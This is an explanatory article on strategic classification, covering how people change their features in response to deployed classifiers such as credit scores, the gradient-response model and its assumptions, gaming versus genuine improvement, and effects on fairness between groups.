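# How people adapt to deployed classifiers: the gradient model of strategic response and its effects on outcomes and fairness

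## How people come to adapt to a classifier

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, usually one that a computer has fitted to past records. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to filter job applications, and universities to help choose students. People who face such a rule have a reason to change whatever it measures, so they pay down debts, retake a test or rewrite a CV. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this adaptation and how it affects the accuracy of the decisions and the people who adapt.

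Adaptation can change a decision because the decision-maker, meaning the institution that trains and deploys the classifier, cannot observe the quality it wants to judge. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) calls this hidden quality the "key characteristic". For a creditor, it is the applicant's future ability to pay. The creditor therefore relies on proxies that correlated with repayment in the past, so an applicant who can change a proxy can change the decision. The only alternative Bambauer and Zarsky see is to stop distinguishing between applicants and allocate loans by lottery or queue.

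### One applicant, two features

A lender might base its decision about a loan applicant on two measured attributes, called features. The first is the debt ratio, which Empulse's *2011 Kaggle competition Give Me Some Credit*, a guide to a public set of borrower records, defines as monthly debt payments, alimony and living costs divided by gross monthly income. The second is the number of open credit lines, which includes loans such as a mortgage as well as credit cards. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month, spends $2,000 of it on debt payments, alimony and living costs, and has three open lines has a debt ratio of 50%. With the ratio measured in units of ten percentage points, the applicant's features are x = (5, 3).

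The lender turns features into a score with a score function f. Here is one invented for illustration:

f(x) = 0.60 − 0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂

The applicant scores 0.44. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5, the cutoff, and so refuses this one.

The lender wants to predict the qualification y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The labelling function h gives the true probability that an applicant with features x is qualified. Suppose h(x) = 0.70 − 0.05x₁, so that this applicant would repay with probability 0.45. The lender never sees h, only past borrowers and whether they repaid.

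Credit lines appear in f but not in h. This can easily happen, since the people with many open lines in the old records may have been those whom other lenders had already found reliable, and opening another line does not make anyone reliable. A feature is causal if changing it changes the true qualification as well as the score. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) use the same borrower records for their simulations and treat the debt ratio as causal and the number of open lines as non-causal. This division is plausible, but it is their judgement rather than a finding from the data.

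The gradient of f, written ∇f(x), lists how fast the score changes per unit of each feature, which here gives (−0.05, +0.03). It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Among steps of length one, cutting the debt ratio by one unit raises the score by 0.05, and opening one credit line raises it by 0.03. The largest gain, 0.058, comes from a step in the direction of the gradient, which takes 0.86 units off the debt ratio and adds 0.51 of a credit line. Most models treat features as continuous, so they allow this step even though nobody can open half a credit line. The gradient's direction depends on the units. If the debt ratio were measured in single percentage points, the gradient would be (−0.005, +0.03) and would point almost entirely toward more credit lines.

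### The order of play

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the subject its name and its standard form, a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". It runs in a fixed order:

1. The decision-maker publishes a classifier.
2. Each individual sees it and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The decision-maker applies the classifier to the changed features.

Economists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The leader commits to a rule, and the follower responds to it. A shrewd leader anticipates that response when choosing the rule.

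*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) had already modeled spam filtering this way. An email provider commits to a filter, and spam senders, who can probe it, rewrite their templates to get through. The model penalizes the sender in proportion to the squared distance between a message's old and new features. Under that penalty, the sender's best move is to shift each message along the filter's weight vector, which for a linear filter is the direction of the gradient. Hardt and colleagues name this as the closest earlier work. They also explain that the still older practice of treating such contests as zero-sum would not suit college admissions, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student.

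The model assumes that the decision-maker publishes the rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy does not last, since rules leak and outsiders can infer a good deal from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Full knowledge is still a strong assumption, and Podimata (2025) grants in a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, that people seldom have it.

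The standard model says exactly what an individual does in the second step. An individual with features x chooses the best response

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

Here x′ runs over all the features the individual could move to, c(x, x′) is the cost of getting there from x, and "argmax" means the x′ that makes the bracketed expression largest. In words, people change their features in whatever way gives them the most benefit after subtracting the cost.

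The benefit comes in two versions. In one, individuals value the score itself, as drivers do when an insurer lowers the premium with every rise in a safety score, so everybody has some reason to raise it. In the other, individuals value only passing the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues use the second version. Their f is the decision itself, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth exactly 2 and nobody puts in 2 or more units of effort to get it. People whom the rule already accepts stay where they are, and so do people too far below the cutoff. Those in between do just enough to pass, in the way that takes the least effort. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that this implies a cluster of people at the cutoff and a gap just below it, a pattern they do not find in real credit scores.

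Both versions assume that everyone wants the same outcome. This assumption suits loans and jobs, but Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) observe in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that it suits recommendation systems less well, because their users want correct predictions rather than positive ones.

The applicant in the earlier example needs another 0.06 of score. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, each new credit line costs 0.2, and each ten-point cut in the debt ratio costs 0.6. The applicant could open two new lines, at a cost of 0.4, or cut the debt ratio from 50% to 38%, which means finding $480 a month and costs 0.72. Both options cost less than acceptance is worth, so the applicant chooses the less costly one and opens two lines. If each line cost 0.6, two would cost 1.2, and the applicant would pay down debt instead.

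When costs simply add up, as these do, people put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear classifiers. If cost instead grows with the square of the distance moved, and people value the score itself, they spread their effort across features. Their best response to a linear score is then a short step along the gradient, x′ = x + η∇f(x), known as the gradient response.

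### Gaming and improvement

Both of the applicant's routes end at a score of 0.50, so a lender looking only at the score could not tell them apart. Opening two credit lines is gaming, a change of features that raises the score but not the true qualification, because the applicant's probability of repaying stays at 0.45. Cutting the debt ratio to 38% raises that probability to 0.51. A change like this, which raises the true qualification, is called improvement.

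Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalize this distinction. They treat adaptation as an intervention and ask what a person's qualification would have been if their features had been different. Their example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled engineers may contribute more, or contributing may make people skilled. Both explanations can produce the same records, but an applicant who contributes more becomes a better engineer only under the second. By their definition, a classifier encourages improvement if average qualification is higher after people respond than before.

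Miller and colleagues show that checking a rule for non-causal features is not enough to tell whether it will encourage improvement or gaming. A high exam mark does not make a student knowledgeable, but if studying is an easier way to get one than cheating, a rule based only on marks will still get people to study. People's response therefore depends on how hard each option is as well as on which features are causal.

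Early work left out the possibility that people improve when they adapt to a classifier, largely because it began with spam, and a reworded spam message is still spam. Hardt and colleagues moved the model from spammers to students but kept the assumption that adapting brings no improvement. In their example, the number of books in the parents' house predicts success at school, so parents who know that a school counts books can buy an attic full and leave them unread. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

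The assumption is also built into how their game is scored. The Jury succeeds when its decision on the changed features matches the true label of the original ones. Admitting a weak student who studied hard and became a strong one therefore counts as a mistake. Shrivastava and colleagues compare this older measure of error with a newer one, which is based on whether the decision matches the individual's qualification after the change.

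The choice between the two measures affects where the decision-maker puts the cutoff. Under the older measure, and with costs that add up as above, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best linear rule keeps its weights and raises its cutoff by the largest score increase that would be worth its cost to anyone. In the loan example, acceptance is worth 1 and each 0.2 of cost adds 0.03 to the score, so the cutoff rises by 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.65. The lender accepts the same people as if nobody could adapt, but an applicant who starts at 0.53 must now open four pointless credit lines, at a cost of 0.8, to get a loan they would have received under the old cutoff without adapting. When there is a single feature and qualification rises with it, the best cutoff under the newer measure lies between the unadjusted one and the raised one.

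Later work asked instead how to choose a rule that gets people to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that a rule which no behaviour can affect would prevent gaming but could not encourage anything useful. In their example, a restaurant on a review site can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in. Each trick raises only one of the two numbers used to rank restaurants, while better food raises both, so a ranking that balances the two makes improving the food more attractive. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) goes further and sets the decision-maker the goal of maximising the population's average true quality after everyone has responded. A college with this goal would judge an admission test partly by how much applicants learn in preparing for it.

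The word "gaming" usually implies disapproval, which Miller and colleagues note tends to reflect the view of whoever runs the system. Bambauer and Zarsky see a benefit in gaming because it gives people some control over how others judge them. The word does not fit every response. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry that parents might give up food stamps to avoid looking risky to a child-welfare tool that considers a family's use of public services. This would improve the family's score but leave them worse off.

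### Differences between groups

Costs differ from person to person. A second applicant might have exactly the same file but live where few lenders operate, so that a new credit line costs 0.6 rather than 0.2. This applicant pays down debt instead, at a total cost of 0.72 compared with the first applicant's 0.4, and ends up better qualified for the same loan. If the second applicant cannot reduce the debt, the loan is still refused. When such cost differences correlate with a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, a rule that treats identical files identically can still disadvantage one group.

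Two common measures of fairness compare groups directly, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out both. Demographic parity requires the decision-maker to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the decision-maker to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue for the second, because a lender could meet the first by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages matched. (Counterfactual fairness, a different approach, asks how the same individual would have fared as a member of another group.)

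Both group measures describe a population at one moment. Adaptation changes who passes the cutoff and, when applicants actually improve, who is qualified. A rule that meets either standard on the lender's old records may therefore fail it once applicants have adapted.

Any classifier that people can see and respond to raises three questions. How do people change their features in response? Do those changes make them better qualified, or only raise their scores? Do the changes benefit the decision-maker, the people who adapt, or one group of those people at the expense of another?

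## The gradient model of adaptation and its assumptions

To find their best response, people would have to know the score at every set of features they could reach. Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use a rule that requires much less knowledge. They had in mind people who treat a published model as advice, such as a doctor who consults a heart-risk tool before recommending a change of lifestyle, or a bank customer trying to raise a credit score. Such people look at which way the score rises from where they stand and take a step that way:

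x′ = x + ηΓ(∇f(x))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at the individual's current features, and the step size η sets how far people move for a given gradient. Γ is a mask that keeps the gradient entries for features people can change and sets the others, such as the entry for age, to zero.

For the loan applicant from the previous section, who scores 0.44, the gradient is (−0.05, +0.03). With η = 20, the step is (−1, +0.6). The applicant cuts the debt ratio from 50% to 40%, opens 0.6 of a credit line and reaches a score of 0.508, just above the cutoff of 0.5. If the applicant had no way to reduce the debt, the mask would set the first part of the step to zero. The remaining 0.6 of a credit line would add only 0.018 to the score, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

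### Deriving the step

Rosenfeld and colleagues simply assume this rule, but it is also what a rational person would do with limited knowledge and a particular cost. Take someone who knows their own score and its slope at x, and nothing about the score anywhere else. The best they can do is extend the slope in a straight line. If d = x′ − x is the change they make, they estimate their new score as f(x) + ∇f(x)·d. Suppose also that the change costs (1/2η)‖d‖², so that going twice as far costs four times as much. The present score f(x) is the same whatever they do, so they choose d to maximise

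∇f(x)·d − (1/2η)‖d‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives ∇f(x) − d/η = 0, so d = η∇f(x), which is the gradient response. If some features cannot change, the individual solves the same problem over the remaining features and gets the masked step.

The individual expects to gain η‖∇f(x)‖² in score, and the cost of the change is half that amount. For the loan applicant, the gain is 0.068 and the cost is 0.034. The applicant's estimate of the gain is correct because the lender's score is linear.

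In this derivation η is the inverse of cost, so doubling the cost halves the step. The model can instead give each person a budget r, the furthest they will move. Someone who wants the largest estimated gain within that budget moves by r∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. This step along the normalised gradient has the same direction as before, but its length no longer depends on how steep the score is. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that many works limit the gradient step with a budget. The two versions are indistinguishable when the score is linear, because the slope is the same everywhere, but they can give very different predictions for people with low scores when the score is curved.

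### How the cost changes the direction

The squared distance charges the same for a unit of every feature. A more general cost is (1/2η)dᵀAd, where A is a matrix of cost coefficients, and the same derivation then gives

d = ηA⁻¹∇f(x)

If A has entries only on its diagonal, each part of the step is divided by its own coefficient. Suppose cutting the debt ratio is four times as hard for the applicant as under plain squared distance. The step becomes (−0.25, +0.6). The applicant now cuts the debt ratio by only 2.5 percentage points, opens as much new credit as before, and ends at 0.47. The lender's rule and the applicant's original file have not changed, but most of the rise in score now comes from new credit, which does not improve repayment.

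Off-diagonal entries make the cost of changing one feature depend on the change in another. For example, an applicant who opens a cheap credit line and uses it to pay off an expensive loan finds it easier to make the two changes together than separately. Adding a d₁d₂ term to the cost, giving (1/2η)(d₁² + d₂² + d₁d₂), captures this because the term is negative when debt falls and credit lines rise. With η = 20, the added term increases the step from (−1, +0.6) to about (−1.73, +1.47). *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) reports numerical experiments in which unqualified individuals changed their features substantially more under costs of this kind than under separate costs for each feature.

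When the cost of adapting is a weighted sum of the absolute changes in the features, a person puts all their effort into one feature. Suppose changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, the person has a budget of B, and gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient. Each unit of budget spent on feature i changes it by 1/cᵢ and raises the estimated score by |gᵢ|/cᵢ, however much the person has already spent. The whole budget therefore goes to the feature with the highest ratio |gᵢ|/cᵢ, and that feature changes by B/cᵢ.

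With the loan applicant's costs from the previous section, the ratios are 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 for credit lines and 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083 for the debt ratio. If the cost of a line rose past 0.36, the applicant would switch completely from opening lines to paying down debt. Under a squared cost, effort would shift gradually as the cost of a line rose. Under the additive cost, people also have no reason to stop, because the tenth unit of effort is worth as much as the first. The additive cost therefore works only with a budget or a cutoff.

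Real costs may lie between linear and squared. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, analyse both. For their experiments with people, they divide the budget into three parts and set a separate constant unit cost for each. Within one part, the best response is to concentrate on a single feature, but this does not hold over the whole budget. With more parts, the scheme comes closer to a squared cost.

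### How much of the score people know

*Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) defines a scale of information levels between knowing the slope at one point and knowing the whole score. An individual with information level K knows the first K derivatives of f at their present features. They use these to build the order-K Taylor expansion of f, a polynomial that matches the score and its first K derivatives at that point, and best respond to it as if it were the score. At K = 1 the polynomial is linear, and a squared-distance cost gives the gradient response. At K = 2 the individual also knows the curvature, and so knows how the best direction will change as they move.

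Xie and Zhang prove that individuals with information level K are sure to best respond to f only if f is a polynomial of order K or less. Such a polynomial equals its own Taylor expansion, so the individual reconstructs the score exactly. Any other function differs from its expansion somewhere, so the individual may choose a response that isn't the best one. Logistic scores fail this condition for every K. So do neural networks, whether they use smooth units or the common ReLU unit, which produces a score made of linear pieces joined at kinks.

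Their example of how badly this can go has one feature, an applicant's ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and an employer who gives lower scores to both underqualified and overqualified applicants. The score is f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5, and the cost of moving from x to x′ is (x′ − x)². An applicant at 0.4 has a score of 0.96 and sees a slope of 0.8. Knowing only this, the applicant moves to 0.8 and expects a score of 1.28, although no score can exceed 1. The actual score there is 0.64. An applicant who also knew the curvature (K = 2) could predict a quadratic score exactly and would move only to 0.48, where the score is 0.998.

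### A logistic score

Logistic regression is a common way to build a score, and the gradient response has some odd properties there. A logistic score first adds up the features with weights, z = 2x₁ + x₂ + b in this example, and then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1 with f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sum z is the log-odds. The gradient of the score is

∇f(x) = f(x)(1 − f(x)) · (2, 1)

Everyone's gradient points in the same direction, but its length depends on the factor f(1 − f), where f is the person's score. That factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1, and about 0.01 at 0.01.

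With η = 2, someone with a score of 0.5 takes the step (1, 0.5). Their straight-line estimate of the new score is 1.125, which is impossible because scores can't exceed 1. The step actually raises the log-odds from 0 to 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. Someone with a score of 0.1 takes a step of only (0.36, 0.18) and reaches 0.21.

The table compares these steps with the steps the same people would take if they knew the whole score curve and faced the same cost. For η = 2, that cost is a quarter of the squared distance.

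| Starting score | Step knowing only the slope | New score | Step knowing the whole curve | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.04, 0.02) | 0.01 | (0.04, 0.02) | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | (0.36, 0.18) | 0.21 | (0.98, 0.49) | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (1.00, 0.50) | 0.92 | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | (0.36, 0.18) | 0.96 | (0.22, 0.11) | 0.94 |

People in the middle put in too much effort because they don't anticipate that the curve flattens as they climb. The person at 0.5 puts in 0.31 of effort for a gain of 0.42, when 0.11 would have produced a gain of 0.32. Knowing the curvature at their starting point would not help this person, since it is zero at 0.5. The person at 0.1 puts in too little effort because they don't anticipate that the curve steepens ahead of them, so they stop long before further effort ceases to be worthwhile.

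A modeller can avoid the small steps of low scorers by having people respond to the log-odds, z, instead of the score. The gradient of z is (2, 1) everywhere, so with a step size of 0.5 everyone takes the step (1, 0.5). This moves a person from 0.1 to 0.58, or from 0.01 to 0.11. The normalised gradient with a distance limit of 1.12 produces the same steps. If the cutoff is 0.5, the person who starts at 0.1 is accepted under both of these versions but refused when people respond to the score.

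The versions of the gradient model make different assumptions about people. Someone who values each extra point of probability equally responds to the score, while someone with a fixed amount of time moves a fixed distance. All the versions are called gradient response, and a claim that low scorers adapt less than others may result entirely from which one is used.

### When only the cutoff matters

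Most classifiers output a yes or a no. This decision is a step function of the score, so its slope is zero on both sides of the cutoff and undefined at the cutoff. People who followed that slope would never change their features. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) point out in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that gradient-based methods avoid this problem by letting people respond to the underlying score instead.

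The full best response to a cutoff needs no such substitution. Suppose the classifier accepts when w·x ≥ b, and cost depends only on distance. Someone below the cutoff who finds acceptance worth the cost moves by

d = ((b − w·x)/‖w‖²) w

and everyone else stays put. For the loan applicant, who is 0.06 short, this is (−0.88, +0.53). The direction is that of the gradient, but the length now depends on the distance to the cutoff. An applicant at 0.49 has a sixth of the gap to close and moves a sixth as far. Under the gradient response with η = 20, both take the step (−1, +0.6), and so does an applicant at 0.40, who ends at 0.468 and is still refused.

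*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) shows that the gradient response moves some people further past the boundary than they need to go, and leaves others short of it even though they have the means to cross it. Overshooting wastes effort but doesn't change any decision. Decisions do change when the model leaves people short of the boundary, so a decision-maker who relies on it will underestimate how many people can get past the classifier.

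### Curved boundaries

When the boundary is linear, everyone whose best response is to move goes in the same direction. If cost equals distance and acceptance is worth α, everyone within a distance α of the boundary crosses it. Adaptation in effect moves the boundary back by α without changing its shape, and the decision-maker can compensate by raising the cutoff.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, analyze curved boundaries, where people move in different directions, each to the nearest point the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts everyone inside a circle of radius r, anyone up to a distance α outside can move in, so after adaptation it accepts everyone who started inside a circle of radius r + α. If it rejects everyone inside the circle, those near the edge leave, and the rejected circle shrinks to radius r − α, or disappears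 when r is no larger than α. In their general formula, a boundary with curvature κ ends up with curvature κ/(1 + ακ), where κ is 1/r around an accepted circle and −1/r around a rejected one. Sharp corners can become arcs, and some stretches of the original boundary no longer affect who is accepted because everyone near them can get in elsewhere.

This means that no classifier can end up accepting only the people in a region smaller than a circle of radius α, since everyone within reach will move in. Neural networks can approximate practically any pattern in fixed data, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that they lose this ability once people respond. In their worst case, each qualified person has unqualified people close by on every side. A flexible classifier would be perfectly accurate if nobody moved, but once people adapt it can do no better than giving everyone the decision that is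 correct for the majority.

That result uses the older measure of error, based on people's original qualifications, so it applies to gaming but has little bearing on people who improve. It also isn't a reason to prefer linear classifiers. In simulations with heavily overlapping groups, the best possible curved boundary was still considerably more accurate than the best straight one.

Curved boundaries also make the best response hard to calculate, which is one reason modellers use the gradient instead. Geary and colleagues restate the problem as finding the change that takes the least effort, subject to two conditions: it must get the person across the boundary, and the effort must be less than acceptance is worth. Their algorithm adds a penalty for failing either condition and raises it while the condition remains unmet. It finds the true best response when the problem is convex, meaning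 roughly that any local optimum is also the best overall, and otherwise finds a good local solution.

Their 2026 paper compared this method with the gradient response on nine datasets, using classifiers trained without accounting for adaptation. For both methods, it counted only moves that crossed the boundary without costing too much. With linear classifiers, the gradient response found fewer successful moves on all nine datasets. On the Give Me Some Credit records, it found successful moves for 3.8% of people, compared with 24.9% for the new method. With neural networks, the gradient response found fewer on eight of the nine datasets.

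The size of the gap varies with the classifier, though. In the 2025 paper, on the same credit records, the two methods got 42.6% and 48.7% of people across a linear classifier's boundary, and 60.8% and 61.2% across an ordinary neural network's boundary.

Training a classifier on a wrong assumption about how people will adapt can make it less accurate than assuming they won't adapt at all. Geary and colleagues trained neural networks to withstand the gradient response and then tested them against the strongest responses they could compute. On the credit records, these networks were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for networks trained as if nobody would adapt. The gap was larger on a dataset of bank customers, at 67.6% compared with 80.8%. On the other seven datasets the differences were small, and neither kind of network was consistently more accurate.

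### Responding to a blurred cutoff

A model can approximate the best response closely and still not match what people do. The best response predicts a crowd at the cutoff and a gap below it, but real credit scores show neither. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that letting costs vary between people does not fix this, because it only changes who moves, and those who move still go to the cutoff.

In the proposed noisy response model, each individual perceives the classifier's weights θ as θ + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They then best respond to the classifier they perceive. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 620 and three people have scores of 600. One believes the cutoff is 612, raises their score to 612, and is refused. Another believes it is 635 and raises their score more than necessary. The third believes it is 680, decides that this is out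 of reach, and does nothing.

The noise affects only what people aim at, so nobody knowingly puts more into changing than acceptance is worth to them. Adding the noise to the final features would have been simpler, but it could make people exceed that amount. The noise also spreads out the crowd at the cutoff, fills the gap below it, and ensures that small changes to the classifier produce small changes in the population. If the weights change by a distance δ, the share of people in any region of feature space changes by at most δ/(2σ). As σ shrinks to zero, the model reduces to the ordinary best response.

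The noise also affects how strict the classifier should be. A decision-maker who expects everyone to game perfectly raises the cutoff, which makes it harder for qualified people to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for a single feature and a cost equal to the distance moved, that the most accurate cutoff under noisy response imposes a strictly lower average cost on qualified people than the most accurate cutoff under perfect gaming.

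The gradient response also produces a smooth population, but it does so by replacing the yes-or-no benefit with a gradual one. Noisy response keeps the yes-or-no benefit and assumes people know it only imprecisely. Two people with identical features always act the same way under the gradient response but may act differently under noisy response.

### What the gradient response assumes

The gradient model requires the score f to be smooth. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, gives everyone in the same group the same score. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the model predicts that nobody will react, even though a tree with a published debt limit gives people an obvious target. Training with the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues also requires the second derivative of f, because the method accounts for people's steps when it adjusts the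 classifier, and each step already contains a first derivative.

The model also assumes that people know the slope, at least for the features they can change. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model groups that each know only part of a linear rule and respond to that part. In one of their examples, changing features is equally hard for both groups, but the first group knows only the weight of the first feature and the second knows only the weight of the second. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, the first group's scores rise by 0.01 and the second's by 0.99. A modeller who assumed that both groups knew the full gradient would predict a gain of 1 for each.

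Knowledge can also be vague or out of date. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), people average what they already believed about the weights with a noisy signal of the true ones, and rely on the signal less the noisier it is. The individuals in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) cannot see the present classifier at all and respond to a weighted mix of earlier ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider errors that all lean the same way, such as underrating the most important feature. Some people then stop short of the cutoff, and others give up although they could have reached it. A few who would have been accepted anyway change their features for nothing. (Whether real people follow the slope is a matter for experiments.)

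The gradient model assumes the same step size, η, for everyone. Rosenfeld and colleagues call η a "design parameter", meaning that the modeller chooses it. They used 0.5 for a wine-quality model in which every attribute could change, 2 when only some could, and 5 for a model of diabetes. In a simple simulation, they found that this choice could decide the result. Small steps led to good outcomes with ordinary training, medium steps only with their own method, and large steps with neither, because people moved too far from the original data.

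If costs differ between people, a single η overstates how far some people move and understates how far others do. If costs differ between groups, the errors will too. Measuring the costs helps, but it is hard to do accurately enough. Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, point out that the response depends on the inverse of the cost matrix, so errors in the smallest costs distort the prediction most. For example, estimating a feature's coefficient as 0.02 when it is really 0.01 halves the predicted change, while the same error in a coefficient of 1 alters the prediction by about 1%. They prove that a decision-maker who guesses the cost can have no guarantee of robustness without further assumptions about the size of the error and the data. Xie and Zhang suggest learning the response instead, by trying many classifiers on a test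 population and recording how people react to each, though they admit that such trials may be expensive.

The gradient model assumes that one person's move does not affect another's score or chances. This assumption fails when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a college admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores and the score is linear, the gradient response raises every score by the same amount. The cutoff rises too, and the ranking stays the same, so the same 100 people get in despite everyone's effort to raise their score. The assumption also fails when features describe a person's contacts, because one person's change then alters other people's scores, and when people copy those who succeeded instead of following the gradient.

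Finally, the modeller has to know which features people can change. Masking a changeable feature omits a way people could gain acceptance, and leaving a fixed feature unmasked allows changes they cannot make. The mask also treats each feature as either freely changeable or fixed, so it cannot represent constraints such as age only increasing, a debt ratio never falling below zero, or the number of credit lines being a whole number.

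The mask can also give the wrong step when the cost links features. In the earlier example, an applicant who cannot reduce debt should open 0.6 of a line. Calculating the full step first and then masking it gives 1.47, because the calculation still applies the discount for a debt reduction that the applicant never made.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also make the invariance assumption, that the relation between features and qualification stays the same after people change their features. This assumption matters for predicting whether the changes make people better qualified, but not for predicting the changes themselves.

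## Theory of when adaptation makes people better qualified

The gradient model predicts where people move, but not how qualified they are after moving. For that, most of the theory relies on the invariance assumption, that someone who moves to features x′ because of the classifier is as likely to be qualified as someone who had those features all along. A move from x to x′ then changes a person's chance of being qualified from h(x) to h(x′), where the labelling function h is the same before and after. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the distribution of the features (the covariates) shifts while the relation between features and outcome stays the same.

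Rosenfeld and colleagues adopt the assumption but call it strong. It rules out unobserved confounders, hidden factors that influence both the features and the qualification. In their example, a linear model of heart-attack risk has a negative weight on alcohol, which might lead a doctor to suggest a daily glass of red wine. If the drinkers in the records were healthier for some other reason, such as higher incomes, the wine will not help the patient.

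The lender from the earlier sections could make the same mistake. If it assumed that its score captured a fixed relation between an applicant's features and repayment, it would expect two new credit lines to raise the applicant's chance of repaying from 0.44 to 0.50, but the true chance would stay at 0.45.

### What past records cannot settle

Past records can look the same whether managing several credit lines teaches people to handle debt or reliable people get more lines. The two explanations imply different outcomes only for people who open a line in order to get a loan, and the records include no such people. More records of the same kind would make estimates more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

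Sometimes the records are not enough to determine the weights. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, describe two features that are always equal in the original population, though only the first affects the outcome. The true weights are (1, 0), but any weights of the form (α, 1 − α) fit the records just as well. If the decision-maker chooses (0.5, 0.5) and someone with features (1, 1) raises the second feature to 3, their score rises from 1 to 2 while their true outcome stays at 1.

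Even where the invariance assumption holds, people may move to combinations of features that hardly anyone in the records had. The decision-maker then has little data from which to estimate h(x′).

### The linear case

Let β be the weights of the score and θ the weights of the true qualification, so that f(x) = β·x and h(x) = θ·x, each plus a constant. The gradient of f is β everywhere, and the gradient response is x′ = x + ηβ. The resulting change in qualification is

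h(x′) − h(x) = θ·(x + ηβ) − θ·x = η(θ·β)

The score rises by η(β·β), which is never negative, but people's qualification rises only if θ·β is positive, meaning that the weight vectors θ and β are less than 90 degrees apart.

If θ = (1, 0), only the first feature affects qualification. Under a score with weights β = (0.6, 0.8), people's scores rise by η and their qualification rises by 0.6η. The effort they put into the second feature does not change their qualification. Under β = (−0.6, 0.8), their scores again rise by η, but their qualification falls by 0.6η because they raise their scores partly by reducing the first feature. Someone looking only at the scores would see no difference between the two rules.

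Ordinary fitting can produce a negative weight like this. If people take a remedial course mainly when they are struggling, those who took it will look worse in the records than those who didn't. A score fitted to those records may penalise taking the course even if the course helps.

For the loan applicant, θ = (−0.05, 0) and β = (−0.05, 0.03), so θ·β = 0.0025. With η = 20, the chance of repaying rises from 0.45 to 0.50, while the score rises by 0.068.

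Doubling the weights doubles everyone's step, so a fair comparison of rules has to hold the length of β fixed. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* limits it to 1. When cost is the squared distance, the rule of length 1 that raises qualification the most has the same direction as θ. With θ = (1, 0), that rule is β = (1, 0), and it raises qualification by η.

When some features are harder to change than others, the most accurate rule differs from the one that improves people most. With a cost matrix A, people change their features by ηA⁻¹β, and their qualification changes by η(θᵀA⁻¹β). Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.8) and the second feature is four times as hard to change as the first. Using the true weights as the score raises qualification by 0.52η. Among rules of length 1, the one that raises qualification most has weights of about (0.95, 0.32) and raises it by 0.63η. This rule predicts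 less accurately because it gives extra weight to the feature that is easier to change.

When the cost of changing one feature depends on changes to another, a rule can make people better qualified even though θ·β is zero. Miller and colleagues give an example with θ = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1), where the score uses only a by-product of qualification. If the cost matrix C is scaled to have determinant 1 and η = 1, qualification changes by −C₁₂. With C₁₂ = −0.5, raising both features together costs less than raising them separately, so people who raise the first feature to improve their score also raise the second, and their qualification rises by 0.5. With C₁₂ = +0.5, it falls by 0.5.

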